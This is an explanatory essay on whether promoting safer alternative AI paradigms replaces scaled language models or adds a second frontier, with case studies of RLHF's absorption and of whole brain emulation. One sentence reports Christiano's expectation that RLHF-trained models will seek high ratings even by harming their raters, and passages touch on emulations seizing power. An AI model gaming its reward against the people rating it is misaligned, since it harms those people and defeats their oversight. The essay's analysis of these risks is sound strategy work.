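# The risk that promoting an alternative AI paradigm adds a second frontier instead of replacing the first

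## What it would mean to replace a paradigm, and why developers might add to it instead

An AI paradigm is a general way of building AI systems. It includes a kind of program, a way of producing it, and a shared view of how to improve it. The dominant paradigm in 2026 is the scaled language model. Its developers start with a large neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, and train it to predict text. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason and act, for instance by writing and running code. When a model falls short, developers usually scale up by training a larger network on more data with more computing power. The most capable systems of a given kind, and the race to improve them, form that kind's *frontier*.

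Some researchers think that scaled language models are unsafe. Nobody writes down such a model's goals; whatever goals it has come from training. Its developers have to infer them from its behaviour, because they can read only a small part of what the network has learned. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with more freedom to act. One response is to study and control these models as they are. Another is to build something else, such as a learner modelled on the human brain, an agent whose designers can prove things about it, a predictor with no goals of its own, or a planner built around a *world model*. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. For example, it might predict where a cup will land if a robot arm pushes it. An *alternative paradigm* is a way of building advanced AI that differs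 in kind from scaling up language models and that people propose at least partly because they think it would be safer.

Supporters of an alternative paradigm hope it will replace language models. Developers may instead combine the new methods with language models, or a second line of advanced AI may develop alongside the first.

Whether an alternative counts as different in kind depends partly on how far back one looks. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander pictures AI systems as an evolutionary tree. His landmarks on the way to current language models are neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer network design that today's language models use (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and models that reason at length before they answer (2024). Well-known critics of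 language models branch off at different points. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun expects human-level AI to use deep learning but not language models, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The branching point matters because an alternative that keeps deep learning also keeps the chips, programming tools and engineers that language models use, which makes the two easy to combine.

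### The bet, step by step

Someone who promotes an alternative paradigm for the sake of safety is betting on a chain of five steps:

1. The alternative works, at a scale where it is useful.
2. It is safer than scaled language models, and stays safer as it becomes more capable.
3. It becomes competitive, so that customers and governments could choose it without giving up much.
4. Developers switch to it.
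5. The old line stops: nobody of consequence goes on improving scaled language models.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that they all succeed is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier ones succeeded. A supporter who gives each step a 70% chance, an illustrative figure, should give the whole chain about 17%. The consequences of failure depend on which step fails. If the alternative never works, the result is mostly wasted money and talent. If it works but is no safer, its promoters have helped build another dangerous technology. If the first three steps succeed but developers do not switch, or work on the old paradigm continues anyway, the world has a capable new kind of AI in addition to the old kind.

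The fifth step is easy to overlook. A new technology can win most of a market while its rival stays in use. The danger from advanced AI does not shrink in proportion to the rival's market share, because one reckless developer with a powerful language model might be enough to cause serious harm.

There are four ways the bet can turn out:

- *Replacement*: developers give up the old paradigm for the new one. The makers of machine translation did this in the years around 2016, when they dropped statistical systems that matched phrases in favour of neural networks.
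- *Second frontier*: developers push the new paradigm forward while the old one continues, so that there are two sources of risk. Image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step have advanced in this way, beside language models and with dangers of their own, though nobody proposed them as a safer substitute.
- *Absorption*: developers of scaled language models take over parts of the new paradigm and combine them with their own systems. They did so with learning from human feedback, a technique that came partly out of safety research and now stands among Alexander's landmarks.
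- *No effect*: the frontier moves on as it would have done anyway. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand as logical rules, ran for decades, and developers built language models without it.

Only replacement removes the original source of risk. Absorption is harder to judge because its effect depends on which part of a method language model developers adopt. Adopting the part that makes it safe may lead to a better result than anything the promoters could have achieved as rivals, but adopting only the part that makes it powerful strengthens the systems they set out to displace. One outcome can also follow another, so a method that has no effect for ten years may still be absorbed later.

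### Speeding up the right technology

The bet is an old kind of strategy. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that one of the earliest examples may be the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, to make aggression impractical.

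The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern version of this idea *differential technological development* in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom argues that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, for instance, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

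In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the idea into a principle. As quoted in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, the principle calls for slowing technologies that "raise the level of existential risk". In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom defines such a risk as a danger that could prematurely wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently destroy most of its potential.

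A new AI paradigm is hard to place in this scheme. A safer kind of advanced AI is protective only relative to the kind it displaces, and if it displaces nothing, it is simply more advanced AI. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples of how difficult it is in general to sort technologies into protective and dangerous. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, yet many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's own 2002 paper counted superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth hastening, because it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put it in that group. He advises having independent people regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work still counts as protective.

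Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He argues that locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar, and he finds it plausible that public opposition stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too costly to develop. This disagreement affects the fifth step of the bet. If Bostrom is right about bans, only total commercial defeat can end the old line. If Nielsen is right, law and public pressure could help end it, and a competitive alternative might make a ban on language models easier to accept.

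Bostrom's concept of a *technology coupling* comes closer to the risk itself. This is a tendency for the development of one technology to bring about another, wanted or not. In *Superintelligence* he describes two forms. The unwanted technology may be a precursor that developers must build before the one they want, or an obvious next step that somebody is bound to take afterwards. In his example, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, people who try to emulate a human brain in software may get a cruder brain-inspired AI instead.

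Alternative paradigms are likely to be coupled to the existing one through their components. Suppose a research group builds a planner from a very accurate world model and a checker that rejects any plan whose predicted result is dangerous. A language model developer can take the world model and leave the checker. *Separability* is how easily developers can take the part of a method that adds capability without the part that adds safety. It is high in this example, but it would be low if the planner's safety and performance came from the same mechanism, because removing the safety would also ruin the performance.

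When the world model ends up in a more capable language model, the group has produced a *capability externality*, an increase in AI capabilities that results from work meant to make AI safer. How much blame the group deserves depends on its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work. If another team would have published an equally good world model three months later, the group has brought the capability forward by only three months. Promoters often have a fair point when they say that somebody would have found the technique anyway. But the same reasoning reduces the benefits they can claim, and even a three-month acceleration can matter if it comes at a bad time.

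### Why developers would rather add than switch

Frontier developers already have the computing power, staff and money to scale any idea that works. They can read a published method and test it on a small scale for little money. If the trial succeeds, they can run the method in data centres they have already built. The inventors, by contrast, must raise money, hire, buy computing time and build a product while the language models they want to displace keep improving.

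An established developer will also find it easier to add to its language model than to replace it. A replacement has to match the model at nearly everything customers use it for. A component only has to make the model somewhat better at something, and the developer keeps its products, its tools and everything the model has learned. Many ideas will therefore be good enough to add as components but not good enough to replace the model.

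A promoter could plan for this by showing that the method works, is safer and causes only a modest delay, then persuading the leading developers to adopt it, perhaps by selling them the company. That is more believable than outcompeting them. It also makes absorption the goal, so success depends almost entirely on separability and on what the developers keep.

Alexander estimates how soon a new paradigm might arrive, in response to people who dismiss AI risk because they think human-level AI needs one and must therefore be far away. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait will be about as long as the time already past. The transformer is nine years old, so an advance of that size should take about nine more years, with a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and a 25% chance within five. (These numbers fit a formula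 in which, if the last such advance was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of an advance is then 50% within *a* years and 25% within *a*/3.) One past interval is weak evidence for a forecast, but Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers will, if anything, bring the next advance sooner than he estimates.

Alexander's expectations for what follows the discovery matter more for the bet. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. Alexander argues that they would not have to do so again, because if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier laboratory willing to bet on it can quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. If he is right, an alternative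 could stop being small, slow and in careful hands soon after it first works well, whereas its supporters sometimes picture that period lasting a long time.

Alexander also gives a reason to expect most alternatives to have little effect for now. He writes that labs will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling language models still improves results. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion in which labs try the proposals they "already have lying around", after which progress resumes where it left off. This is one essayist's forecast of how companies will behave, and he does not support it with a survey of their research budgets. If he is right, labs will usually ignore an alternative until language models stop improving, then suddenly try it. That should worry anyone who promoted an alternative but hoped a stall would give the world time to prepare, because they would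 have helped to shorten the stall.

His forecast fits whole paradigms better than it fits their components. His own list of landmarks includes training on human feedback and long reasoning before an answer, and developers added both to language models while scaling was still producing gains. A laboratory that would never base its main training run on an unproven paradigm may adopt a useful component of it the same year.

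### The case for betting anyway

A supporter can accept that the bet will probably fail and still think it well worth making, because the stakes may be so large. Bostrom's 2002 paper proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose, again only for illustration, that scaled language models carry a 20% risk of such a disaster and that an alternative would carry 2%. A project that raises the chance of replacement by one percentage point then lowers the total risk by 0.18 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected saving of about 14 million lives, more than most research programmes can offer, even without counting future generations.

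Losses count under maxipok too, so a full break-even calculation would have to subtract the cases in which the project adds danger. How much these cases matter depends mostly on how dangerous the present paradigm is. *Superintelligence 27* lists pessimism about the control problem, the problem of getting a superintelligent system to do what people want, among the views that favour promoting brain emulation, and such pessimism favours promoting other alternatives too. For someone who thinks that language models will almost certainly end in disaster, a second frontier adds little to a risk already close to its maximum, but someone who expects them to turn out fine would be taking on a large new risk for a small gain.

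Supporters can also use Alexander's forecast to argue their case. If laboratories will one day adopt whatever proposals are available, people who care about safety have a reason to make sure that a safe, working one is among them. The argument is good when a method has low separability. But a laboratory in a hurry to get past a stall will take whatever restores progress, and its developers will then be most tempted to leave out the parts of a method that make it safe, if those parts can be separated from the rest.

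## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that language model developers took over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI developers, made it practical for modern neural networks in 2017, partly out of concern for safety. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and it has been a standard part of language model training ever since. Because developers have already absorbed this method, people can argue about the effects of that absorption using evidence as well as forecasts.

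RLHF was only a training method, though, and its developers wanted to improve language models rather than displace them. The case therefore can't show whether companies would switch to a rival paradigm or stop work on the old one. It also can't show how often language model developers take over safety ideas, since people remember this method because it succeeded. It does help explain why those developers adopt a safety idea, and it shows how hard it is to decide afterwards whether the inventors did any good.

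### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. Designers usually write the reward as a formula, such as the score in a video game. For many goals nobody knows how to write one. People can tell a good summary from a bad one without being able to define the difference, but they can't sit beside a system and rate everything it does over thousands of hours of practice. RLHF reduces the work by training a second network to predict their judgements:

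1. The system in training, called the policy, produces two or more outputs for the same task.
2. A person says which output is better.
3. Developers fit a *reward model* to many such comparisons. This is a network that gives any output a single score.
4. They train the policy, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that get high scores.

Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and go round again.

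The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If *r*(*A*) is the reward model's score for output *A*, the chance that a person prefers *A* to *B* is taken to be

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = exp(*r*(*A*)) / (exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*)))

The predicted chance that a person will choose one option over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

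The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. Developers of language models therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the policy maximises

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

where π is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that the original model would almost never have given must earn a much higher score to be worth giving.

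### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down. They connected this with a central worry in AI safety, that a system might maximise a simple reward formula in ways its designers never wanted. In their tests, people compared video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. In the best-known test, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

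With 700 human comparisons, the system did nearly as well on eight standard robot tasks as it did when trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the system never got past the first level of Qbert. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its surroundings. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage.

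They also found the weakness that the penalty is meant to limit. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, one Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better.

Paul Christiano saw the method as a step towards harder problems, above all how people could supervise systems whose work they can't easily judge. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to prove them wrong so that work on these harder problems could begin. One proposal, iterated amplification, would give the human judges AI assistants. Another, debate, would have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both needed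 something like RLHF as a foundation.

Language models were part of the plan from the start. An early prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, and in 2019 the team finished its first language model project with RLHF. Some of its members later began applying the results to products.

That work led to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often failed to do what a user asked. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons), and the researchers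 used the rankings to train a reward model and a policy.

People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time (plus or minus three points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, improving the alignment of existing models (how well they do what people intend) was a better use of money than training larger ones.

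Those results would give a company good reason to adopt the method. The researchers also tried to make it easy to adopt. Their first version made the model worse on some standard tests of language ability, a loss they call an alignment tax. They greatly reduced this tax by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training, and they note that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

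The gains in safety were less even. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it showed no improvement in bias. When asked to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted.

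Separability is therefore low for responsiveness to human wishes, which a developer can't leave out while keeping the usefulness, because they are the same thing. It is high for the choice of which preferences the model learns, since a reward model can learn whatever preferences the raters express, and the developer chooses the raters and writes their instructions. Developers can even more easily leave out the harder safety work that RLHF was supposed to lead to, because a company can sell a model without waiting for amplification or debate.

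When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model with the same method as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that this stage of training aims to produce outputs that people will like and find useful, whereas the earlier stage only imitates raw text from the web.

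By 2025 developers had added, on a large scale, a second kind of reinforcement learning in which a program supplies the reward, for example by running tests on code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Such rewards cost little to produce and are harder for a policy to exploit than a reward model. They have driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Programs can't check tact or whether a refusal was sensible, so developers still use preferences for these, often with AI models doing some of the rating. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described such a mixture for its R1 model in 2025, with automatic checks for reasoning tasks and reward models for general ones. Most frontier developers don't publish the proportions they use. In 2026 RLHF still shapes how models behave towards users, but it is no longer the main way of improving their mathematics or code.

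### Did it speed up AI?

Christiano published his defence of the work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that experience with real systems teaches them things that theory can't. He answered the charge of speeding up AI by saying that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He expected the method to matter more over time, but thought others would almost certainly have developed it by then anyway.

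In a footnote he added much later, Christiano makes what he calls wild guesses about how much his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 accelerated AI. He thinks it probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guesses that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

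The main critic was Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* appeared. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Later in the discussion under the post, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after Reuters reported an estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

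Some of the disagreement was about what to count. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% in that total. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building highly capable systems and that there was some chance of a much larger effect on the race. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, his estimate for the method is at least four to eight weeks. That estimate isn't comparable to Christiano's "few days", which covers one person's contribution and already allows for what others would have done.

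The two also disagreed about how ChatGPT would have fared with the next best training method. Christiano thought that imitation of good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, because people were mostly reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to two years of progress they hadn't noticed. There is some evidence on this, none of it decisive:

- **InstructGPT.** In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but far from the difference between a product and no product, and better example answers might have narrowed it.
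- **Two earlier OpenAI models.** OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation of outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Users in the discussion disagreed about how much better the newer one was, and the two may have differed in other ways. The older model also depended on human ratings, so it is a poor stand-in for a world without human feedback.
- **Sydney.** Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies, had apparently been trained without RLHF. Habryka took it as a sign that the alternatives weren't commercially viable. But the account of its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter pointed out that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

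One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does more to prevent terrible ones. This would fit all three cases. It would also support Habryka's position, because a large company's decision to release a chatbot depends heavily on how bad its worst answers are.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, it may not have needed these particular researchers. The 2017 paper itself supports Christiano's view on this point. Christiano and colleagues list a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. They claim the scale as new. Christiano adds that Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would obviously have tried this approach or something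 equally good.

Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives too, so his work didn't show what a purely commercial team would have done. He also said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind is a partial exception, because it published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and was one of Sparrow's senior authors, so Sparrow was hardly an independent discovery. There is no clear example of a company that arrived at RLHF for language models without help from the safety researchers. This makes a delay of a year or more believable, though ChatGPT's success would have given every company a strong reason to catch up, however OpenAI had trained it.

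Habryka also recalled, with some doubt about the details, Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that companies would already have been working on RLHF if it removed an obstacle to selling language models. If Habryka remembers correctly, the argument failed badly. A lack of commercial interest in a safety method may only mean that companies haven't yet noticed what it is good for.

Another commenter argued from replaceability that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma is false, but replaceability can't make a harmful project beneficial. If the work brought RLHF forward by *d* weeks, and each week did *b* units of good for safety research and *c* units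 of harm by speeding up AI, the net effect is *d* × (*b* − *c*), so a small *d* makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its sign.

Whether the work did good overall therefore depends on what safety researchers gained from having the method early. Christiano concedes that he expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well even with GPT-3. He says the best argument against his having had much impact is that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models. However, the work did little commercial harm in its early years, because there was hardly any market for language models yet.

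Christiano's other defences would matter even if nobody else had been going to invent RLHF. He argues that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then to speed up more abruptly, and that most useful safety research will happen once systems are close to being dangerous. Both claims depend on how the world would have used a delay, and one reader asked whether it wouldn't be better to decide together not to rush. Whether RLHF makes a given model safer than imitation does is a separate question, which has to be answered by comparing the two systems. Christiano himself expects that models trained this way will try to get high ratings, if necessary by means that harm the people who rate them.

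Promoters of an alternative paradigm will find it harder than Christiano did to say that someone else would have done the work anyway, because they usually seek money and talent by arguing that the large companies are neglecting their idea.

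## Whole brain emulation and the AI it might produce on the way

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into software closely enough that the program thinks and behaves as that person would. Some AI safety researchers have favoured it as a route to advanced AI because such a program would start out with human values. Emulation would be a separate paradigm, unlike RLHF, which is a training method that developers could add to their language models. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, so the dispute is mostly about what an unfinished attempt would give other AI developers.

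### Scan, model, run

Whole brain emulation, as Anders Sandberg outlines it in *Can software suffer?* (2014), starts with a detailed scan of one brain's structure. Researchers then turn the scan into a software model and run it on a computer.

According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. The scanning methods that can pick out single synapses across large volumes destroy the brain, because they work only on dead tissue, which laboratories slice or swell and then photograph under microscopes.

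A finished scan gives only a wiring diagram. To run it, researchers also need to know how neurons respond to signals and how their connections change with experience. Scientists understand responses over milliseconds to seconds fairly well. They know much less about learning over hours and days, partly because they can't photograph the same synapse before and after learning. Most existing simulations leave learning out. An emulation without it might act like the original person for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

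As of 2026, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of a tiny worm, which moves in roughly the right way but can't learn. Researchers finished mapping a fruit fly's brain in 2024, but nobody has yet mapped a mouse's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, Max Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s, if models of much smaller brains succeed first. He adds that human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

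### Why start from a person?

Nobody knows how to specify values such as fairness or happiness for a machine, but a faithful copy of a decent person would already have them. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that brains tolerate small errors, and that psychologists and psychiatrists know something about spotting antisocial tendencies in human minds. He also doubts that the first emulation could seize power, since none of the world's billions of human-level minds has done so.

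Few supporters of emulation have seen it as the final stage. Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, called it "not a stable resting point" but a possible help in building safe AI. The hope is that emulated researchers, chosen for their ability and character, would solve the safety problem before anyone built something more powerful. The idea still has supporters, and the title of the Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) presents emulation as a means to safe AI.

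In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted all the supposed benefits of whole brain emulation, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*. People understand how human minds perform, but they would know much less about a modified one. Emulations might bring slower and more manageable change than other AI would, but he found the reasons for expecting this unclear. They might also have human values, but people often aren't very nice. He added that copying someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job, in which case a company could have a useful emulated worker before it had one with the original person's values.

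### Neuromorphic AI and the second transition

Bostrom's main objection is that trying to emulate a brain may first produce *neuromorphic AI*, a cruder technology that borrows some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular person. It may come first because its developers need only enough understanding to make something intelligent and can fill the gaps with their own algorithms, while emulation requires all the details that make a person who they are.

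Eth also considers neuromorphic AI the least safe kind. He says it would be messier than AI designed from scratch, so developers would find it harder to give it the values they chose, and it would lack the compassion that a copied person might have. He draws the relation between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve, with safety falling as AI becomes more brain-like, then climbing steeply as it approaches a faithful copy.

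Even a successful emulation would leave a problem that Bostrom calls the second transition. AI that doesn't have to follow the brain's design can probably become more powerful than any emulation, so somebody will probably build it eventually. If emulations come first, humanity has to survive both their arrival and the later arrival of this other AI, rather than the single dangerous transition it would face if the other AI came first.

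The second transition might be easier if emulations already existed. They would be quicker and perhaps cleverer than biological people, so the gap between the new AI and those trying to control it would be smaller. The group that developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to build the next kind of AI without being rushed. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI built from scratch carries a 20% risk of disaster and the arrival of emulations a 5% risk. Developing emulation first would then be safer only if the emulations cut the later risk from 20% to below about 16%. If there were also an even chance that the attempt produced neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30% risk, the emulations would have to cut the later risk to about 5%.

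Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but that the overall effect was unclear. He thought the case for promoting it was better for people who were pessimistic about controlling other AI and less worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, or a world with many competing powers. They would also need to expect emulation and other AI to arrive at about the same time, and to want superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

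The timing condition looks much harder to meet than it did in 2014. A push for emulation can change which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive close together, and language models have advanced far faster than brain scanning. Some promoters of emulation no longer need it to come first. The company Eon's pitch, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, treats superintelligence as part of the world that emulations will join, so emulation would be a second frontier by design.

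### The argument for emulation first

Eth accepts that there would be a second transition and still prefers emulation first. He thinks the second transition is the bigger danger, and that a team of clever, ethical, fast-thinking emulations would have a better chance than biological people of making the new AI safe. But he prefers this order only if the emulation effort doesn't make it more likely that neuromorphic AI arrives first.

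To meet this condition, he recommends research on nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside living neurons. He expects the probes to help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, because emulation probably needs such detail and neuromorphic AI may not. He admits that they would also make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before AI built from scratch. He accepts this because he expects the race between emulation and neuromorphic AI to be closer, so the same push is more likely to change its outcome.

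Much of Eth's case depends on speed. He cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. The 2026 memo estimates no more than about five times. In its central estimate, one emulation would need the equivalent of 20,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), costing $40,000 an hour. An hour of emulated work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. These figures assume a detailed simulation of each neuron, and cheaper methods may exist, but a 1,000-fold speed-up looks out of reach for the first emulations. Without it, Eth's team would have little advantage over a well-funded institute of living researchers.

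Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked which order of research would make emulation least dangerous. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, since the first emulations would then be more numerous. They also favoured open science and open-source software, provided that people could keep the computers running emulations secure. Otherwise, openness might make things worse.

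They were mainly concerned with how emulations themselves might affect the balance of power. Their preference for scanning before understanding still makes sense for someone worried about absorption, because a developer can't easily reuse a scan that nobody understands. Their preference for openness is harder to defend on that view, because it would give every AI company the project's partial results as soon as they appeared.

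### Why half an emulation might be worse than none

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, develops Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI into a broader argument. He thinks that a true emulation would be very good for humanity, and that a project which got anywhere towards one would probably do harm. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. **Partial emulations come first.** Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others. Researchers will therefore be able to emulate many parts long before they can emulate a whole person. He counts tools and knowledge as well as programs, so even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron qualifies.
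2. **Partial emulations are useful to AI developers.** A whole emulation would be powerful because it contained the processes that make people intelligent. Well before finishing it, the project must have got some of these processes working on a computer, and AI companies are very good at finding uses for such things.
3. **Machine learning will fill the gaps.** Where researchers can't measure how something in the brain works, they can train a network to do the same job. Each replacement makes the result more capable without making it much more human.
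4. **Safety requires nearly everything.** An emulation that lacks some part of human psychology might be clever but have no decent values, and might not be safe to run at all.

Researchers already use the method in the third step. Benson-Tilsen cites two 2024 models of parts of the fruit fly's brain whose makers set some parameters by training on behaviour or on task performance. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), physical limits on recording will force researchers to extrapolate from partial data for mice and humans. Benson-Tilsen imagines a copy that matches its original for 30 seconds and then diverges, because its learning rules came from training and differ from a human's. Its makers would also have shown AI companies how to turn brain data into a more capable machine.

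Separability, in the sense used for other alternatives, is very high until the project is almost complete. The work produces capabilities piece by piece, before there is a whole person to provide the safety.

Benson-Tilsen draws a curve of value to humanity against progress towards a whole emulation. The curve starts at zero, drops below it as partial emulations appear, and stays negative for most of the way, rising sharply only when the emulation is nearly complete. He says that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad", and that a project which makes much progress will most likely end up in that range.

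Whether the project is a bad bet depends on more than the shape of the curve. It is worth attempting if the chance of finishing, multiplied by the good that finishing would do, is greater than the chance of stalling partway, multiplied by the harm that stalling would do. If stalling is 20 times as likely as finishing, finishing has to do more than 20 times as much good as stalling does harm. That could be true, since an emulation that prevented human extinction would do an enormous amount of good, while a stalled project might only bring dangerous AI forward by a few months.

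Benson-Tilsen gives no figures for these quantities. He thinks superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity, a belief that usually makes people more willing to gamble on alternatives. But in the discussion under his post, he says human-level AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and adds that nobody agrees with him. Someone who expects that much time has more to lose by speeding up AI development.

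### What defenders reply

In the same discussion, one defender of emulation proposed starting with flies and mice and moving on to primates, checking each copy against the animal's behaviour. He was confident that an emulated mouse would never turn into a runaway superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that somebody else could take the emulated cortex, make it much larger and train it by ordinary machine learning. The defender also thought leaks hardly mattered, since AI companies have no trouble making progress on their own. Benson-Tilsen answered this point better, arguing that people want emulations because they expect them to do something existing AI can't. If so, the project must at some point put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it.

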